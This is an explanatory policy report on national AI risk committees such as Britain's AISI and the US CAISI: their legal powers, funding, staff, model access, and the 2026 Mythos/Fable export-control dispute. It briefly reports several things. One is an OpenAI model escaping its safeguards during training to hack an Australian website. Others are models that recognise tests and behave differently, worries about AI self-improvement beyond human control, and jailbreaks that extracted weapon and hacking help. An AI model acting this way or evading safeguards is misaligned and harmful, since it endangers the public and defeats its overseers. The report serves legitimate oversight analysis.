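# National AI risk committees: where to place them and what legal power to give them

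## What is a national AI risk committee?

A national AI risk committee is a government body that reviews advanced AI systems for serious risks to the public, such as help with a biological weapon, large cyberattacks, or a system that escapes its operators' control. Hardly any of these bodies are called committees. Britain has an AI Security Institute, the United States has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the European Union has an AI Office, and a bill in Congress would create an investigations board. The term covers all of them, though their names are a poor guide to their powers. It excludes companies' own safety boards and regulators that review AI as part of a single product, such as a medical-device agency that checks a diagnostic tool.

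Most of these bodies focus on frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, and on the frontier developers that build them. "Most capable" is too imprecise for a legal definition, so laws usually set thresholds based on computing power, spending or revenue.

### Origins and changes of name

The British body began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which started work in April 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). It became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and on 2 November 2023, during the international AI summit at Bletchley Park, the government made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute (AISI). A day earlier, the US Commerce Department had announced that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its measurement and standards agency, would lead a US AI Safety Institute, according to Brookings' *A technical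 AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025). The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* nevertheless described the British institute as the first in the world.

The British claim still has some merit, because AISI opened with a team that the taskforce had spent four months building, while the American institute took shape over the following year. The American institute gathered a consortium of more than 280 organisations in February 2024, signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August, and published its first evaluations of their models in November and December. Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore set up similar institutes.

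Both of the original bodies changed their names in 2025. Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced on 14 February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better fitted the institute's work on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, in partnership with the Home Office, as the UK government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

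The American change came on 3 June 2025 and had a more combative tone. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, but the institute's tasks changed less than his rhetoric suggested. Like its predecessor, CAISI would sit inside NIST, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. One new task was to guard American companies against burdensome regulation by foreign governments.

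### Six functions, from advice to a stop order

An AI risk committee may advise, test models, investigate incidents, set standards, license or approve models, or stop them. This list runs roughly from least to most power over companies, though a committee that can demand a company's records in an investigation has more power over it than one that only sets voluntary standards.

An advisory committee needs almost no legal basis, since a minister can invite experts and listen to them. One American example is the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that advises the president. It was created by statute, although its work does not require one.

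Testing needs the developer's consent, or a statute that makes consent unnecessary. AISI works by consent. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out what its testers would look for:

- capabilities that could help criminals or weapon-makers
- effects on society, such as manipulation and bias
- weaknesses in a model's safeguards
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving operators or self-replication

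The same paper described the institute as "not a regulator". The institute would not be responsible for decisions to release a model and would not certify any model as safe. In a pre-deployment review, an outside body tests a model before its developer releases it. The public may learn the results after the release. For example, the American institute published its pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model on 18 December 2024, thirteen days after the full version went on general release. Models already on the market are easier to examine, because a tester can buy access or, if the developer has published the model itself, download it. A government can therefore study a Chinese model even if its developer has signed no agreement.

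A body can investigate an incident using public facts and volunteered evidence without special powers, but only a statute can oblige a company to hand over logs or let its engineers testify. In November 2026, House Republicans proposed a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board would vote on whether to open a case, establish the causes of a major cyber incident and recommend ways to prevent another. It could not regulate anyone, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability on the basis of its findings. Air-crash investigations have a similar arrangement, because people tend to talk more freely if the investigator is not also the prosecutor.

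Standards can be voluntary or binding. CAISI helps industry write voluntary standards, which any agency with technical staff can do. A binding standard is a regulation, and a US agency may issue one only if Congress has given it the power to make rules on that subject.

Under licensing or approval, which needs a statute, a developer may not release a model until an authority agrees or a waiting period ends. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes one such proposal, the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, access to a model before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version, along with information on training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, which it could extend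 by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. A presidential order of 2 June 2026 had already created a voluntary framework under which developers may offer the government up to 30 days' access. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

The strongest function is to stop a model that people already use. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can call on the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses. No American AI risk committee has such power. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for government authority to halt the deployment of models that pose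 a catastrophic risk. A milder power is the corrective order, a binding instruction to fix a specified fault while the model stays in use. Either power needs a statute that sets out what evidence the authority must have and how the company can appeal.

### What a statute does and does not add

Putting an AI body "into law" does not settle what it can do, though politicians often speak as if it did. A body may exist purely by executive decision, have its existence and duties written into statute, or hold statutory authority over companies. The easiest way to tell these apart is to ask whether a minister can abolish the body without going to the legislature, and what happens when a developer refuses to cooperate.

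AISI and CAISI both exist by executive decision. A minister can quickly create, rename, move or close such a body. In July 2026 the British government scrapped the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed AISI, and moved AI policy to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister (MLex, *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*, 2026). The UK government's *AI Security Institute* page now lists AISI as part of the Cabinet Office. The newest such American body is the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced in October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on AI risks (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

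Her objection is fair as a matter of law, but executive bodies have so far lasted better than one might expect. AISI has survived a change of governing party, a change of name and the abolition of its department. Its American counterpart survived the revocation of President Biden's AI order, which Trump signed on his third day back in office. The revocation did end the one part of the order with real force, which used the Defense Production Act, an older statute, to make developers share test results with the government. Brookings says many people criticised that step. An executive can sometimes use an existing statute to gain power over companies in this way, but the next executive can give up that power.

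Codifying a body means writing its existence and duties into statute, so that it closes only if the legislature passes another act or the original act set an end date. CAISI may be the next body to be codified. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June, would require the Commerce Department to set up the centre within 60 days and would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Developers' agreements with it would remain voluntary, and its director would not have "any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". The bill also forbids federal, state and local governments to use what a developer tells the centre to regulate that developer's related activity, presumably to keep companies willing to share information. The whole section would lapse after five years, so codification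 would make CAISI harder to close only until then.

Only a law on the pattern of the American AI Security Act changes the answer for a developer that refuses.

The National AI Advisory Committee shows that a committee can gain little from being set up by statute. Congress required it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill. Under the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* section, the secretary of commerce "shall" establish the committee after consulting five other senior officials and the White House science office. Its legal basis is unusually solid, and the law even exempts it from the rule that federal advisory committees expire unless renewed.

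Its duties, though, are to advise the president and the National AI Initiative Office on thirteen subjects and to send a report to the president and Congress at least once every three years. Safety appears in that list only as the question of whether the Initiative, the government's own programme of AI research and coordination, deals with it adequately. The section gives the committee no power to see a company's model, demand a document or require an answer to its advice. It therefore barely counts as an AI risk committee.

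The committee's page, *National AI Advisory Committee*, lists eighteen sets of recommendations, including one from November 2023 on reporting harmful AI incidents and one from December 2023 on how to run the new AI Safety Institute. The committee's members included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and James Manyika of Google. On 28 January 2025 the committee approved a draft report for the incoming Trump administration, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). The terms of nearly all the listed members ended in April 2025. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page, last updated in July 2026, lists no scheduled meetings, and the names of current members are available only on request. The statute can guarantee the committee's existence but does not seem to guarantee that it meets.

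### Money and state law

Congress approves spending in two steps. An authorisation is a law that permits spending on a purpose, usually up to a stated amount. An appropriation is a separate law that provides the money. The House bill would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but the centre would receive none of it until Congress appropriated it. Congress had already appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026, although no statute had codified the centre, as the bill would. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called the $20 million "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew the right figure.

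Pre-emption means that federal law displaces state law. It matters because states can also regulate AI, and a company that must follow many state laws has a strong reason to want one federal law instead. Suppose a state requires developers to report a serious incident within three days, and Congress then passes a law that allows fifteen. If the federal law is a floor, it displaces only weaker state rules, so the three-day limit still applies in that state. If it is a ceiling, it also displaces stricter state rules, so the fifteen-day limit applies everywhere.

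*Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House draft from June that would codify existing programmes and pre-empt state AI laws for three years. Lau and colleagues note that by November Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, which she had written with Obernolte, so that it would set a minimum standard and displace only less stringent state laws. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

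### The three choices

A government that wants an AI risk committee has to choose a host department, the ministry or agency that houses the committee and whose head it answers to. There is no settled view on which host to choose. CAISI sits with the standards-writers at the Commerce Department, AISI sits close to the prime minister, and the rival American proposals would use an intelligence agency or the Department of Homeland Security. The host largely determines what information a committee can see and whom it can hire.

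The government must also choose the committee's powers, which can range from giving advice to issuing stop orders. For the stronger powers, it must determine whether the legislature can lawfully grant them and has the votes to do so.

It may also ask whether a national government body is the right venue. The case for one rests largely on access to secret information. AISI's founding paper argued that only governments can test for national-security dangers, because the tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. Representative Josh Gottheimer, the New Jersey Democrat behind the NSA bill, similarly says that private testers lack both the capacity and the security clearances. The three alternatives are a regulator funded by the industry and supervised by the government, as American stockbrokers have; private auditors licensed by the government; and an international body, which could in principle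 test a model once on behalf of every country where people will use it.

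## Who has the people, computers and model access needed to judge AI risk?

A government body with access to secret information has a reason to test frontier models, but it also needs people who know how to run the tests, computers to run them on, and access to the models. Companies have the most of all three, and some governments have far more than others.

### Companies pay more

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, consider people the scarcest resource. Few researchers can test a frontier model in a scientifically valid way, and more and more of them work in the private sector. Nguyen saw the problem from inside government as chief AI officer at the NSA, and Tabassi did as chief AI adviser at NIST.

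Pay explains much of the difficulty in staffing government AI institutes. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), senior leaders aside, earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000, and many of them gave up pay packages worth millions, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, budgets a similar $195,200 for a typical researcher at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). That was the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and CAISI has to use special hiring authorities to pay more.

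Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that expert testers could easily earn more elsewhere. He wanted CAISI to recruit them for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is realistic, but people on short tours leave soon after they have learned the job, and their next employer may be a company whose model they have just tested.

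### How far CAISI lags behind AISI

Published comparisons disagree on how much larger Britain's AISI is than America's CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, gives AISI almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, claimed in February that AISI had ten times CAISI's funding and ten times its staff, in a statement included in the Office of Senator Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026).

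Most of the disagreement about CAISI's funding is over whether to count a loan. CAISI's appropriation for fiscal 2026 was $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years. It also had a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. Adding half of the loan to the appropriation gives the $15 million that Transformer and IFP use. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September, puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, or roughly $89 million at the October 2026 exchange rate. That is 5.9 times $15 million and 8.9 times $10 million, so "ten times" overstates even the higher ratio.

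The larger sums in British announcements, including the £240 million that AISI received in 2025 and the £360 million total that the New York Times gives, cover more than one year. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. CAISI's loan covered a period ending on 30 September. The president requested $27 million for the centre for fiscal 2027, but in November the Associated Press still put its allocation at $10 million a year.

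The trade body's claim about staff is much harder to defend. AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026 by the New York Times' count, while AISI itself claims more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. If AISI had ten times CAISI's staff, CAISI would have had little more than ten people to fill six teams. Transformer's ratio implies about 30. As a rough check, at IFP's cost of $350,000 for each technical employee, including overheads, $10 million would pay for about 29 people and $15 million for about 43, with nothing left for computing. Thirty is therefore a reasonable estimate, though not an official headcount.

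Staff turnover may already be too high at the US centre, officially called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since about September. The Associated Press reports that the administration dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April, that his successor resigned after a few months, and that the head of NIST now fills in. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page, updated on 30 September, lists no vacancies in any of the centre's six teams. In October the White House was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials into its own offices, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information.

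AISI also has more money per employee than CAISI, at about $890,000 against roughly $500,000 in fiscal 2026 for CAISI. If all 100 AISI employees earned the £145,000 maximum, salaries would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of its budget. Even after pensions, taxes and senior pay, a good deal should remain for computing, contractors and research grants.

The United States could afford to close the gap. IFP calculates that if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing as Britain does, CAISI would have $850 million a year. IFP asks for only $84 million, enough for CAISI to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned to it. For comparison, in July 2026 the federal government pledged $5 billion for the use of AI in scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

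### Computers matter less than they seem to

A country's total computing power is a poor guide to its ability to review models. The United States has most of the computers that train frontier models, but they belong to companies, and CAISI cannot use them without permission. CAISI also needs far less computing power than training takes, because a tester only has to run the finished model, usually on the developer's machines. IFP sets computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or about $6 million of its $84 million budget.

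Public computers are important when a government wants to study a model without the developer's help or do safety research that companies neglect. Britain has set aside £400 million for new chips for its national AI supercomputer, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. Of this, £150 million is for chips that run finished models. In the United States, the Department of Energy has the big public computers and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

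American capacity is scattered, and the Energy Department's computers are one example. CAISI has the testers, but IFP expects it to depend on experts at Energy or Homeland Security for tests involving nuclear or biological weapons. The intelligence agencies know most about foreign AI projects. CAISI is tiny even by the standards of NIST, whose Information Technology Laboratory has a budget of more than $168 million. Access to models is uneven too. CISA, the agency that defends American infrastructure against cyberattacks, still could not use Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release in April 2026, even though Anthropic had withheld the model from the public because it might find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks.

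### How a tester gets access

According to Nguyen and colleagues, developers give testers access to unreleased models at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, and for one release at a time. A tester who had access to the last model therefore has no right to see the next.

Typically, the company and the government body first sign a general agreement about testing or research. Before a release, the company gives the testers access to the model, and they try to get dangerous help from it. AISI's team, for instance, got a chatbot to provide a recipe for anthrax by sending it thousands of automated prompts after it had refused direct requests. The testers then report the weaknesses to the company, which tries to fix them and tells the testers what it did. Some findings are published, but AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

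This arrangement has led to fixes, and secrecy is sensible when a finding would show others how to cause harm. But the company also controls what the testers can learn. AISI's researchers do not get information about how the leading models are trained. They can see that a model refuses a dangerous request without knowing whether its developer trained it on the test questions, or on material that makes the refusal fragile. AISI also studies whether models recognise a test and behave differently during it, which outsiders could judge more easily if they could see how the models were trained.

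### Models that stay inside the company

Pre-deployment review begins when a company plans to release a model. If a company uses a model only internally, to write code, run experiments or help build its successor, the model may never be reviewed. Outsiders cannot buy access to it either.

An AI model can do harm before it is released. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had got past its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. A review in the last 30 days before release would have come too late. AISI raised a larger worry in a letter to the British prime minister in November. Companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months",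 according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If that happens, it will happen first in unreleased models.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore want any agreement with the developers to cover internal, undeployed systems, and to tie that access to several years of funding so that companies cannot quietly withdraw either. Internal access is a lot to ask for. A model in training changes constantly, so there is no single finished version to test. Testers may also need to see logs, security controls and the work the company gives the model, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Reviewers can bargain over a planned release because the company wants to get the product out, but they lack that leverage over an internal model with no launch date.

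### How many people would each review get?

A 30-day review, the period in several American proposals, sounds manageable for one model. The load looks different once several developers release models in the same month. Take September 2026, and make the following assumptions:

- US developers release six frontier models in the month, counting each major new version separately. Six is an illustrative figure, since the true count depends on where the law draws the line.
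- Each review lasts 30 days, and the months on either side are equally busy.
- CAISI has 30 technical staff, all of them work on reviews, and they divide their time evenly.
- AISI has 100 technical staff under the same conditions.

With six releases a month and a one-month review for each, six reviews run at once. Releases in neighbouring months matter because a model released on 3 September would have entered review on 4 August, alongside models due out in August. A staff of 30 would have five people for each model, and AISI would have about 17.

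| Case | Reviews at once | CAISI staff per review | AISI staff per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six releases a month, 30-day reviews | 6 | 5 | 17 |
| Three releases a month | 3 | 10 | 33 |
| Six releases, 60-day reviews | 12 | 2.5 | 8 |
| Six releases, half the staff on reviews | 6 | 2.5 | 8 |
| Six releases, 60 days, half the staff | 12 | 1.25 | 4 |

The cases with half the staff are probably closest to reality, because CAISI has seventeen tasks under the AI Action Plan, including voluntary standards and the study of foreign models, and some of its people manage partnerships. The 60-day cases assume the government uses the extension in the American AI Security Act every time. The Act's repeat reviews of modified models would add to the workload.

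Five people could check a model reasonably well if the tests already exist. One might cover biology and chemistry, another cyberattacks, another the security of AI agents, and the other two general capabilities and the report. AISI's red team, the group that attacks a model's safeguards, took about six hours to get hacking tips from a new OpenAI chatbot, so a small group can find a serious fault quickly. Finding no fault is much weaker evidence about a model's safety than finding one. IFP points out that a model's performance depends heavily on the software around it, so testers have to try different set-ups and then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see how it reached an answer. With one or two people per model, CAISI would mostly rerun old tests.

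Most of AISI's 100 researchers also have other work, and extra staff would not help either body assess a model that its developer refused to hand over.

### Does the committee belong where the developers are?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American companies, although Google's DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The main challengers, such as DeepSeek, are Chinese. If a committee should be in the country where the research is done, it should be in the United States, with a separate Chinese body for Chinese models.

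Jurisdiction is the best reason to accept that argument. Congress can require a company in California to open its systems to inspectors. The British Parliament can make testing a condition of doing business in Britain, but it has little power over a model that runs only on servers in California. The US government can also limit what foreigners can test. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Such controls could presumably shut out foreign testing institutes as well as foreign customers, unless the government made an exception.

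Being close to AI companies matters less, at least for ordinary tests. A tester in London can send prompts to a model in California almost as easily as a tester in San Francisco, where CAISI has an office. Being nearby helps more with internal models, because inspectors may have to work on a company's premises and question its engineers.

The United States has a larger pool of researchers to recruit from than Britain but has made poor use of it. CAISI employs only US citizens, which rules out many of the foreign researchers in American laboratories. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, headed CAISI for four days before the White House removed him. Transformer reports that the White House's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. Xander Davies, the American who heads AISI's red team, studied at Harvard and chose London over a technology job in San Francisco. The top ordinary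 salaries are nearly the same at both institutes, so pay cannot explain why AISI has hired so many more people, but stable funding and political support probably do.

The main objection to an American host is capture, in which a reviewer comes to serve the industry it should check. A government that sees its AI companies as a national asset has reasons to go easy on them, and critics of CAISI's closer ties to the White House told the Associated Press that its findings could be muted to please the industry. Moving the committee abroad would reduce this pressure but not remove it. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are to give British biosecurity work up to £200 million in credits for free use of their models. That is three times AISI's annual budget, although the credits are not for AISI itself. Several of AISI's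 leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining, a costly precaution that other bodies might copy.

Britain's record more directly answers the claim that only the home country can do the work. AISI says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. It published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. That comparison may be unfair to CAISI, because some of its work may be secret and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments. Still, a foreign body with enough good people has clearly done useful tests on American models.

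Britain's AISI tested the companies' models because they allowed it to. It was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, which is impressive for Britain but suggests that other countries may struggle to get similar access. As long as review is voluntary, a committee's staff and reputation matter more than its location. But a committee meant to compel American developers, or to inspect their internal models, has to be American.

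### What a country without a frontier developer can do

Most countries have neither a frontier developer nor an institute that companies are eager to work with. They can still buy access to models and test them for dangers that matter locally, such as attacks on their power grids or safeguards that fail in their languages. A small team can do this with little computing power, and it needs no special agreement with the developer if the ordinary terms of service permit the tests.

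A country can learn more from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The AI Security Institute compared their cyber skills with those of closed models and found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A country can therefore use its own computers to examine roughly the hacking ability that the leading companies were selling half a year earlier. It learns nothing about the closed models' safeguards this way, but it gets some idea of what criminals will be able to download.

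A country can also investigate incidents on its own territory. After the attack on the Australian health website, the attacked machine's logs were presumably in Australia, even though the model's developer was not. Australia opened its own AI security centre in 2026, the year after Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, visited its government leaders. Countries that cannot afford a centre may be able to use AISI's expertise, which the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered to other governments in November (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Without such help, they can test a closed model only once it is on sale, when a warning can no longer delay its release.

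## What can a review body achieve without legal power?

A warning before release gives a developer time to fix a model. Britain's AISI has had more chances to give such warnings than almost any other public body. Westminster Brief reports that Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, told the House of Commons in May 2026 that AISI was "one of the only labs in the world" to have worked with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models. No law required any of those companies to give AISI access.

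### What AISI has changed

AISI has tested models including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in 2025, and Mythos, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026. In November 2024, AISI and its American counterpart reported on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers used jailbreaks (prompts or techniques that get around a model's safeguards) that anyone could find online, and these worked in most cases. The model had been on sale for four weeks when the report came out, and it remained on sale afterwards.

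Later tests had more effect. In September 2025, OpenAI said AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI changed the product in response to some of these reports. In response to others, it retrained its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. The same month, Anthropic said British and American government testers had helped it find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic said it redesigned part of its safeguards as a result, instead of fixing only that flaw.

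These accounts come from the companies, as do the system cards (the safety documents published with each model) that list AISI's findings on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. The developer decides which findings to publish and how serious to make them sound. The fixes are probably real, because a company is unlikely to invent a flaw in its own safeguards to please a government tester. But they are fixes to safeguards, and no developer seems to have said publicly that it postponed or cancelled a launch because AISI asked.

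Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, made this criticism in the same Commons exchange, saying that AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. Her example is a little unfair to AISI, which concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Narayan replied that some of the images were illegal anyway and that the government would enforce the law. But even if AISI had tested perfectly for such images, xAI would still have decided whether to release Grok.

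### CAISI's difficult year

CAISI also depends on companies' consent, but in 2026 most of its trouble came from its own government. In April, the administration removed CAISI's director after four days. In May, it took down a section of the Commerce Department's website that described testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft; according to Transformer, it gave no explanation. In June, it stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

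Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it went on testing frontier models throughout. In 2025 its testers found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent that, in some circumstances, would have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

CAISI could still get into the laboratories, but it had little influence in Washington, and nobody in the federal government had a legal duty to listen to it. Transformer describes CAISI as only peripherally involved when the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and when it delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

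### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 was supposed to make government testing more regular. In May, the White House had invited AI executives to the Oval Office for the signing of an earlier version, but cancelled overnight after Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, lobbied against it, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and the signed version allows up to 30.

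The order required the Treasury, the Department of War, the NSA and CISA to develop, within 60 days, a classified set of tests for a model's hacking abilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA decides which models cross the threshold. A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies and may then offer early access. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has only a consulting role in designing the tests. Since the threshold concerns hacking, a model that was good at designing pathogens but mediocre at breaking into computers would apparently not meet it.

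Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* explains that the 30 days come before the developer gives its other partners access to the model. Press reports often wrongly describe them as a period before public release. The difference matters for a model like Mythos, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations but not to the public. Ideally, government testers would see such a model before those organisations did.

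A company can decline to take part without penalty, because the order excludes mandatory licensing. But ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used other means to take a model off the market.

### The Mythos and Fable episode

The dispute began before the models were released. Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organisations that were to receive early access to Mythos, and officials approved it. Anthropic later disclosed that roughly 50 more already had access, and White House officials complained that the company took days to name them. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Officials at the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA then wanted export controls, while others urged caution. *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post report reprinted in The Spokesman-Review,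 bases this account on two unnamed White House officials. A person close to Anthropic told the Post that the company had not withheld the name of a partner and had quickly cut off the Korean firm.

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers from the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic had spent thousands of hours in total attacking those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

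Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a narrower way around them. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it to White House officials, who encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Jassy told Bessent the same day (Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*).

On Friday Bessent met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials. They spent much of the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined three calls and argued that the officials had misunderstood the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which draws on reporting by Politico. The Commerce Department, led by Howard Lutnick, set a 90-minute deadline. Officials had meanwhile decided to ask Trump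 to authorise export controls, and at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received the department's directive. It barred all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before the decision, but its results had little effect on it. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday, three days after Fable went offline.

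The administration reversed itself in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to receive Mythos 5. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to find a way to reopen access. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable became available to the public again the next day.

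#### Where the accounts differ

The main sources agree on the dates, Amazon's role and who issued the directive, but they disagree about motives. Nolan's sources say the flaw came up during a call that Jassy had already scheduled on another subject, while Politico's source says Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. Some officials said Amodei was unreachable at first because he was at a wellness retreat, a claim Anthropic called "absolutely false". Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that the directive was never made public and that much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the story.

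One official's justification looks weak. He told the Post that Anthropic had failed to comply with the voluntary testing regime under the June order, but the agencies still had seven weeks to design it. The complaint about the Korean company is a more plausible motive, because it would explain why a flaw in Fable led the government to restrict Mythos as well.

The flaw may have been minor. It essentially involved asking Fable to read some software and fix its faults. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it tried the same exploit task on eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight completed it. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, but other laboratories could easily repeat the test.

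Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong". CAISI was therefore more useful in ending the ban than in imposing it. But the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments that same month, so the public knows its verdict only from Anthropic, the company it was testing.

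#### Voluntary cooperation under threat

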